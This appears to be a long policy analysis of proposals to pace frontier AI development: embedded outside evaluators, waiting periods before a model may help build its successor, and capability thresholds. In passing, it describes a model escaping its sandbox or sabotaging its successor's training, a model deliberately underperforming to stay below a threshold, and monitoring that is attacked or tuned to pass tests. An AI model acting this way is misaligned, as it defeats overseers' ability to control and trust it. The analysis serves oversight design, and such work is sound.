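Apollo Research gives two more reasons for evaluators to work inside the companies. First, during internal deployment, a misaligned model might start running somewhere in the company without supervision, or sabotage the training of its successor, long before an outside tester receives it. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and what staff do after an alarm. An insider can examine these procedures, which testing the model alone would not reveal. For example, according to METR's *Updates* page, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

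"Roughly employee-like" access is vague, because employees of the same company see very different things. Few people at a careful company can copy the model weights, and evaluators could do most of their work without that ability. Payroll and legal advice have little to do with risk controls. Computing budgets, training methods and executives' discussions about whether to delay a launch are harder cases. A junior engineer would not see all of these, but they often determine whether a company keeps a safety promise under deadline pressure. A drafter would do better to list the subjects evaluators may look into than to compare evaluators with employees. The principle gives evaluators only access, so they could not stop Heron's training or order the company to repair its monitoring.

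OpenAI's version gives evaluators narrower access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic. On November 16 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give each one the access its assessment needs. Apollo has six people there for four months to check specific claims, such as the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators who check a fixed list of claims are less likely to find problems outside it.

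### Anthropic's evaluators

METR's staff started work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Amodei's first essay, and stayed for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic announced the arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

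Anthropic has two other evaluators. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture, where a team tests models and their safeguards and assesses alignment. In October it added SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier companies, although it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. These ties fit poorly with Anthropic's own requirements. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)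 requires an evaluator to be independent and rules out holding shares in the company or depending on it financially.

The rules on publication have changed since the summer. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review or remove any part of it, though it did neither. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still redact information that is not public, but METR may disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material.

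METR published two reports on November 5 under terms of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that a company might prefer not to disclose. The other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measures how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

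The review based on a single document was published in full, while eleven weeks of much deeper access produced conclusions that readers largely have to take on trust. Some of this is unavoidable, because an evaluator who sees more secrets will also write more that the company wants to protect. But the redactions also affect legislators. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report in late November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. That request seems fair, since competitors would learn nothing from a copy the committee kept secret. A US statute could settle the matter in the United States by giving the responsible agency a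 right to the unredacted version.

### How bank supervision works

Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, finds this the most familiar of Amodei's principles, because bank supervisors also keep examiners on site. At the largest US banks, these examiners work for a federal agency, such as the Federal Reserve or the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and have a legal right to the bank's records. Examiners of national banks may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years.

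Examiners report the problems they find to the bank in writing. The Federal Reserve calls these "matters requiring attention" or, if they are urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". The findings and the bank's ratings are confidential, and the bank may not publish them without permission. If the bank does not fix the problems, the agency can issue a formal order, which is normally public. It can also remove executives and impose fines that can exceed $2 million a day for the worst violations. In the extreme case, a bank can lose its deposit insurance, which few banks could survive.

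METR's powers at Anthropic are nearly the opposite of a bank examiner's. METR can publish its conclusions but can't enforce them, while a bank examiner can force a bank to fix problems but must keep the findings confidential. Secrecy makes some sense for banks because news of a bad rating could cause depositors to panic, but frontier AI companies have no depositors. Trade secrets and security are still reasons for secrecy, but they justify redacting details and rarely a whole conclusion.

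Examiners with all these powers can still do too little. Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank. Supervisors had underestimated some of the bank's problems, but they had seen many of them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest rate risk, a main cause of its losses, in 2020 and 2021, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk, but it failed before they did. They also spent months preparing an agreement that would have required management to fix problems, but never delivered it.

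Barr's team found that a policy change had made supervisors slower and more reluctant to escalate. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. An AI agency would probably face the same pressure and have less time to act, because a frontier company can train and replace a model in the months that the Federal Reserve spent on an unfinished agreement.

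### Karpf's objection

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this kind of monitoring fails without fines like those behind bank supervision, which he finds missing at Anthropic. He quotes Gyges (2026), who in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic, and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it has shared a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she audits would normally count as having a conflict of interest.

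A statute would at least partly answer the complaint about authority, because a company could no longer remove its evaluators. But a penalty for refusing access would not punish a company for ignoring what the evaluators find. Amodei's outline puts the power to block a model under testing and thresholds, so a drafter would have to connect the evaluators to that power. If an evaluator reported that Heron's monitoring had failed, the law could give the agency ten days to order a repair, halt internal deployment, or explain in writing why it had done neither. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank suggests that the deadline matters as much as the power to act.

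Monitoring can have some effect without such penalties, so Karpf goes too far in claiming that it does not work. METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring gave the company specific weaknesses to fix, and its November report led a parliamentary committee to ask questions within weeks. California can already penalize a company for breaking its own safety framework, and a published report could give the state's attorney general the evidence. But all of this depends on companies continuing to let evaluators in, and the companies that most need watching are the least likely to do so.

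His argument about pay is harder to address in a statute. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will either eventually apply for one of those jobs or not be good enough to get one. Banking has the same pay gap and a partial remedy. A senior examiner may not work for a bank she supervised until a year after she leaves the agency. A longer ban would better protect independence but would put off some good applicants. Higher salaries would also help, and they are feasible, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

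Karpf's own comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. That was well under 1% of Andersen's revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose the client, but the partners who ran the account had far more to lose. Accenture as a whole is likewise much too large to depend on Anthropic, so a regulator should ask how much of the evaluating team's budget comes from the company it evaluates.

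Penalties and salaries do not solve the problem that evaluators have no agreed way to do their job. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, notes that companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. An AI evaluator often can offer only a judgment, rather than a figure that can be recalculated like a bank's capital ratio, and the company can find another expert who disagrees. This makes the redactions more harmful than they first appear, because other researchers need to see the evidence to work out better methods.

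### What a statute would have to settle

The drafter would first need to decide who appoints, pays and can remove the evaluators. Anthropic chose its own. Under a statute, the agency could assign evaluators, either government employees or staff from licensed private organizations, and pay them from a fund that every frontier company contributes to. Banks fund their supervisors in much the same way, by paying fees to the agency rather than to the examiner. A company could ask the agency to remove an evaluator for misconduct but could not remove one itself. Rotating evaluators regularly, perhaps every two or three years, would make them less likely to identify with the company they watch.

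Companies have good reason to worry about their trade secrets. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could accidentally carry a training method from one to the other. Outsiders are also a risk. METR (2026) disclosed in an August post that attackers stole a key for using public models in March, then probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Separate teams for each company would reduce the risk of leaks, as would criminal penalties like those federal employees already face. Evaluators could also work only on the company's equipment, though the company could then see which files they open. The agency should receive every report in full, and an official should decide if the evaluator and company disagree about what to redact from the public version.

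When evaluators find a danger, they need to know whom to tell and how fast. Suppose one of them discovers on a Friday evening that Heron is still inside the supplier's server. She should immediately tell the company's security team, which can cut the connection, and tell the agency within hours. The agency could then make sure the supplier knows. The law should require these reports, because an evaluator who is merely allowed to report can be pressured to wait until Monday. She should also be able to go directly to the agency if her organization hesitates.

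Protection from retaliation has to cover the company's staff as well as the evaluators. At OpenAI, Apollo Research may not publish information from conversations with employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing rumors, but it could also lead managers to ask who talked. Employees would need legal protection for anything they tell an evaluator in good faith, and a way to speak to evaluators without their managers knowing.

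The evaluator METR relies on AI companies for free computing and early access to models. A company could punish METR for an unwelcome report by withdrawing both, at its other offices or on its next model, without mentioning the report, and the motive would be hard to prove. Congress could therefore write the law to presume retaliation whenever a company cuts an evaluator's access within, say, 90 days of an adverse finding, unless the company shows that it had another reason.

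## A waiting period before AI improves AI

Outside evaluators can watch a company hand more and more of its research to its own models, but they have no power to slow that shift. Amodei's fourth principle would slow it by placing limits on using a new model to develop later ones.

### From filtering data to building a successor

Amodei complains that people treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as something a company either does or doesn't do (quoted by the mathematician Olle Häggström in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He sees a range instead. At one end is work that AI companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data or making their chips do mathematics more efficiently. At the other is full RSI, which people neither take part in nor understand. Amodei thinks AI is not capable of full RSI yet but may be soon,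 and that it would be dangerous for any company to try it.

Most current work falls between these extremes. Parekh describes a middle stage in which AI does most of the research while people supervise, and believes the industry has reached it. Anthropic is not the only company at this stage. Constantin reports that, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

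A law against the whole range would forbid ordinary software work, while one against full RSI alone would be easy to satisfy on paper, because a company could keep one engineer to approve changes that nobody understood. Amodei therefore wants a "principled way to draw a line" between the two, and suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. It could start using the model for safety and security work immediately, as Anthropic's own trial allows. A statute should state this exception explicitly.

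Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier sections, finishes training on April 1. Under a 90-day rule, staff could use it that day to look for security holes in the company's network, but an older model would have to do the research on Heron's successor until June 30. If Heron broke out of its sandbox in May, the company would learn about the problem before Heron began working on its successor. Under a 14-day rule, Heron would already have been doing that work for more than two weeks.

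The rule limits when a model may do AI research, regardless of the kind of research. It would stop Heron from writing a simple data filter for the next model on April 2, but the rule alone would let Heron build that model unaided on July 1. Amodei calls the principle a speed limit "to prevent full RSI", but a waiting period only delays full RSI.

The rule does limit how often the cycle can repeat. If every model has to wait 90 days before it can help build a better one, the cycle can repeat only about four times a year, compared with 26 times for a 14-day wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and keeps the chain reaction from running away (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). The limit would hold however fast the models became at research, though each cycle could still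 bring a large improvement.

### How much AI already speeds up the work

The best public evidence on the pace of RSI comes from METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's public estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

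A faster index does not show that AI is the cause, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR is confident that growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several limitations of METR's estimate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased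 models.

Outsiders who looked only at released models would see less evidence of acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they could conclude that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to its old rate. Recent internal models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and make that conclusion hard to defend. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that wishful thinking biased the measurement.

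All this is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up and weaker evidence that it has doubled. The estimate of how much of the speedup came from AI is an informed guess, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a formal test for acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet the test. A doubling in the pace of progress, to two years' worth of improvement in one year, would also meet it if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still more acceleration.

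In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2." *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. METR therefore thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

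On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published a system card stating, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

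The policy allows expectations to count because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research that caused it is already finished. In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

This is an argument for Amodei's waiting period over a law that takes effect once research has sped up by some factor. Such a law would depend on either a measurement that arrives late or a forecast that only the company can check. A waiting period requires a date and a comparison of two models' abilities, and an agency can get both in time to act on them.

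### The 14-day trial

Constantin describes a shorter wait that Anthropic has set for itself. After a frontier-advancing model finishes training, the company must wait 14 days before letting it help make later models more capable. Amodei announced this together with a six-week delay to pretraining, and calls the wait an experiment that may be extended. He thinks even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Anthropic will also learn which uses are hard to classify before Congress has to define them.

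The trial is still less than a quarter as long as the shortest period Amodei wants in law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competition and to investors' pressure for new models. Rivals could use the 90 days to gain on a company that waited alone, but a law would make them wait too.

Häggström rejects this excuse. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, and he wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally. He also calculates that the trial would gain only 84 days (6 × 14) if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway RSI from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its models, and if all progress stops during each wait. Häggström means both assumptions to be generous to Amodei, and the second is very generous because nothing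 in the trial stops research from continuing with the previous model.

### What a wait costs in time

A simple calculation shows how much the previous model matters. It is an illustration with invented speeds, not a forecast. Suppose the old model makes research go *a* times as fast as it would without AI, and the new one *b* times as fast. During a wait of *w* days, the company gets through *aw* days' worth of unaided research. The new model would have needed only *aw/b* days for the same work. The wait therefore delays the next model by the difference:

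delay = w − aw/b = w(1 − a/b)

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, a 14-day wait costs about 5 days and a 90-day wait costs 30. The cost rises if the new model is a bigger improvement on the old one:

| Length of wait | a = 2, b = 3 | a = 2, b = 4 | a = 2, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 30 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 45 days | 72 days |

A company loses little by waiting when its new model is similar to the last one. It loses much more when the new model is far more capable, but that is also when it has the most reason to test before proceeding.

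The formula holds only if the research lasts longer than the wait. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases in 2026 at 49 days. At the same speeds of 3 and 2, research for the next model that took 49 days with the new model would take about 74 with the old one. Under a 90-day rule, the old model would finish the research before the wait ended, and the delay would be about 25 days instead of 30. The company would then have two new models waiting at once, and a longer wait would not delay the second model further.

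The speeds in the formula must also refer to research progress as a whole, so it would be a mistake to use figures such as the roughly 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why productivity and overall progress differ so much. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods, so methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast to find methods two to three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers must work ten times as fast for overall progress to double.

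Suppose a new model raises the researchers' own speed from 10 to 20 times the unaided rate. Using those speeds directly, the formula gives a delay of 45 days for a 90-day wait. But under Cotra's square rule, doubling the speed of labor makes the search for better methods only about 1.4 times as fast, so the delay is about 26 days.

The formula gives Häggström's figure of 84 days when *a* is zero. With speeds of 2 and 3, his six 14-day waits would gain 28 days. Six 90-day waits would gain 180 days, provided the research on each model lasted the full 90 days. In September Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". At these speeds, six waits would have to last about six months each to gain one year.

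More detailed simulations also fall well short of a year. Gould and Bostock used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The totals exceed a single wait because the delays accumulate over several generations. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project gives its own estimates for two earlier milestones:

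| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and both posts rely on the AI Futures Project's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He still supports a waiting period and wants it to be longer.

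Häggström is therefore right that a 14-day wait gains very little time. The legal version would gain a few months, but it could not provide most of the time Amodei asked for. Those months are worth having if the company uses each wait to look for faults in the new model.

### How a company could get around the rule

Even those few months depend on the rule covering what companies actually do. A company could avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into many small ones. Suppose the law requires a wait for any model at least 5 points better on a capability index, and the company introduces a 2-point upgrade every three weeks. If it compares each upgrade only with the previous one, it never has to wait, even though its researchers are using a model 8 points better after twelve weeks.

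annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on LessWrong, has a good answer to this. The developer would compare each new version with the last model that had completed its wait. The third upgrade, 6 points above that model, would then have to wait. annawang would also penalize a developer that wrongly claimed a model was exempt, and set a minimum level of ability so that the rule did not catch harmless models. The law should fix the method of measurement in advance as well, since METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 by analyzing benchmarks in different ways, and a company would naturally prefer the analysis that kept it below the line.

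A developer could also get around the rule by using an unfinished model. Anthropic's 14-day wait begins after training, but a copy saved a month before training ends might be nearly as capable as the finished model. Under annawang's proposal, the wait applies to copies from every stage of training and starts when the developer registers that exact copy with an auditor. The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training because a block would lead developers to save fewer copies for testing, while new research ideas would pile up for later use.

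Relabeling research as safety work would be harder to prevent. A team might use Heron to study why AI agents lose track of their instructions during long tasks. The results could make the next model safer, but would almost certainly also make it more capable. Under annawang's stricter rule, a waiting model could be used only for safety testing. This rule is simpler to check but would rule out valuable security work. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh says its models found many of them.

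The exemption would be better based on where a team's results go than on what the team calls its project. Exempt teams could use Heron freely, but nothing they produced with it could enter the successor's code, data or training plan until the wait was over. If a safety fix could not wait, an evaluator could approve that one change. annawang suggests a similar emergency exception, in which the auditor lets a company use one named copy early to deal with a specific incident.

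The new model's outputs need a separate rule. On its first day, Heron could write a million worked solutions to programming problems, and the company could train an older model on them. The older model would pick up some of Heron's skill without Heron taking part in the research. Or the company could store the solutions and train Heron's successor on them on day 91, having used the wait to prepare. To prevent both, the law would have to permanently ban training other models on anything Heron wrote during the wait, except for approved safety fixes.

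The principle also doesn't prevent a company from selling a new model during its waiting period. A rival or a contractor working for the developer could then buy access and use the model in its own research. Amodei's wording seems to cover such use because it refers to "future frontier AI models" in general, but the seller would struggle to tell a rival's research from ordinary programming. Legislation could instead forbid each frontier company from using any model, including another company's, for capability research during that model's waiting period.

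### What an inspector would need to see

An embedded evaluator could enforce most of this, but only with records that the law required the company to keep:

- **Copies of the model:** a dated fingerprint of every saved copy that the company tests or uses, along with its scores. The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short code computed from the weights. It changes if the weights change and does not reveal them.
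- **Use of the waiting model:** which copy handled each request, which person or AI agent sent it, and for what project.
- **Computing jobs:** what ran on which machines and for how long. A company could simply fail to register a copy, but it would find it harder to hide the computing power that produced one.
- **Training data:** which model wrote any machine-generated material, and when.
- **Changes to code and training plans:** which model wrote or suggested each change.
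- **Outside access:** accounts with other AI companies, and contractors' use of new models.

With these records, an evaluator could pick a hundred changes to the successor's training code and trace each one to its origin. If any came from Heron before June 30, the company would have to explain it.

AI agents produce far too many requests for people to read, so the evaluator would need software to sort them, preferably run by a model that had already completed its waiting period. Much of the recording may happen anyway. Zinner reports that Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity when operating at its acceleration threshold, and to use AI to look for worrying behavior by staff and models. The evaluator would need access to the original logs as well as the company's summaries.

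No log would record all leakage. A researcher who sees Heron solve a hard problem during a safety test will remember the solution when she goes back to work on Heron's successor. The company could keep the safety testers and the successor's developers apart until the wait ends, but then some of its best researchers could not work on the safety tests.

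## Capability thresholds that slow the whole industry

Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, would make the speed of progress depend on safety, unlike a waiting period, which ends on a fixed date whether or not the company has used it to fix anything. He considers two methods for the whole industry: a limit on computing power for capabilities research, and thresholds that block more capable models "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in the wording Lifland quotes. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but more "enthusiastic" about thresholds because of the incentive they create. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls the first method an input limit and the second a safety gate.

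### Two companies at the same level

Suppose two companies, Northgate and Calder, have equal computing power and each uses 60% of it for capabilities research. Each company's best model scores 160 on a general capability index, and each expects its planned successor to score about 170. But their safeguards differ. When evaluators plant 100 simulated break-ins in the logs, Northgate's monitoring catches 97 and Calder's catches 60.

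One possible law would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power, a level that Larsen and Dean analyze in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Another would set a threshold at 165, which a company could pass only if its monitoring catches at least 95 of the 100 break-ins.

| | Northgate | Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limit of 15% | Must cut capabilities research to a quarter of its present level; may train the new model whenever it gets there | Same |
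| Threshold at 165 | May train and use the new model now | May keep using its old model and improve it up to 165; must repair its monitoring before going further |

The compute limit does not reward Northgate for its better monitoring, and it would not reward Calder for catching up. It does leave both companies with spare computing power that they are not allowed to use on capabilities, so they give up less by using it for safety work. Larsen and Dean want the companies to use it for safety research and for serving customers, but a company could use all of it for customers.

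The threshold gives Calder a direct financial reason to improve. If it loses $300 million for each month its new model is late, and the repair costs $400 million, the repair pays for itself by bringing the model forward two months. Calder may also lose customers to Northgate during the delay. But Calder is rewarded for passing the test, so if it can tune its monitoring to recognize the evaluators' fake break-ins, it may do that instead of making the repair.

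The threshold also doesn't guarantee a slowdown. If both companies catch 97 break-ins, neither has to slow down, and if both catch 60, both stop at 165. The compute limit slows both from the first day. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, by a year. That is several times the delay the AI Futures Project expects from a 60- to 90-day waiting period.

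Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company logs every job on its chips, classifies each as capabilities research or something else, and publishes the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. Classification is the weak point. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but concede that they have no crisp definition. A cap on capabilities research set as a share of total computing would also rise whenever the company bought more chips. To avoid this, Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests tying the cap to the company's computing budget at the end of 2026. Even then, better methods would let researchers get more out of the same chips.

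A threshold applies to every company in advance, whereas officials can block an individual model only after they test it and find an unacceptable risk. The threshold stops Calder before its new model has been built, so nobody has found a fault in it.

### Scores, hours and operations

The 165 in the example leaves out the hardest part of the drafting, which is deciding what to measure.

The most obvious way to define a capability threshold is by a score on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, or on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private benchmarks so that companies cannot tailor their models to the questions. A single benchmark goes out of date once every new model gets nearly full marks. An index can add harder tests, but that may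 change the scores of older models, so the law would have to specify a version and a way to update it. A company just below the threshold could also train its model to do badly on purpose. And a general score may hide a specific danger, because a model with mediocre overall results could still be very good at virology.

Task length is easier for legislators to understand. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. A law could set its threshold at, for example, one month of human work. But the tester would need month-long tasks and people to time on them. Fifty tasks with three people each would take more than 12 years of skilled labor, and models might pass the threshold before the test was ready. The required success rate also matters, because a model that completes half of day-long tasks may be reliable only on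 much shorter ones.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is the simplest measure because a company can state it before training starts. California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. A federal law with the same threshold could miss them. Some earlier proposals had the opposite problem. Mowshowitz complains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that their compute thresholds were too low.

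### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed another measure eight days before Amodei's essay. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a model. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually came, *p*₂ to the second, and so on up to *n* tokens, then:

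perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss.

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured it on text from its own codebase held out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be. He wants companies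 to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

One advantage of the measure is that nobody has to guess in advance which skills will be dangerous. It has also held up while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

Its biggest fault is that it covers only pretraining. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Faisal gives the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's log-perplexities with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

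| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and could do far more.

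A limit on pretraining alone could also make companies rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total surprise of 120 (the sum of the negative logarithms). A company that splits the passage into 120 tokens reports a log-perplexity of 1.0, while one that splits it into 160 reports 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would reach the same limit sooner. A regulator could largely correct for this by testing every model on the same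 secret text and dividing total surprise by the number of characters rather than tokens.

Deliberate gaming would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that immediately, but a company could make a subtler change. Teaching the model to assign a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.4 to one token in every 50 would raise log-perplexity by about 0.17, enough to hide more than a year of progress at OpenAI's current pace. The company could later reverse the change with a little extra training. Larsen and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to read the training code and data, and to retrain a copy of the model to recover any hidden ability.

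*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) explains that a lower perplexity, even when honestly reported, does not always indicate a more accurate model, because the measure also rewards confidence. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is always right but only 55% sure scores worse than one that is always 95% sure but wrong 10% of the time.

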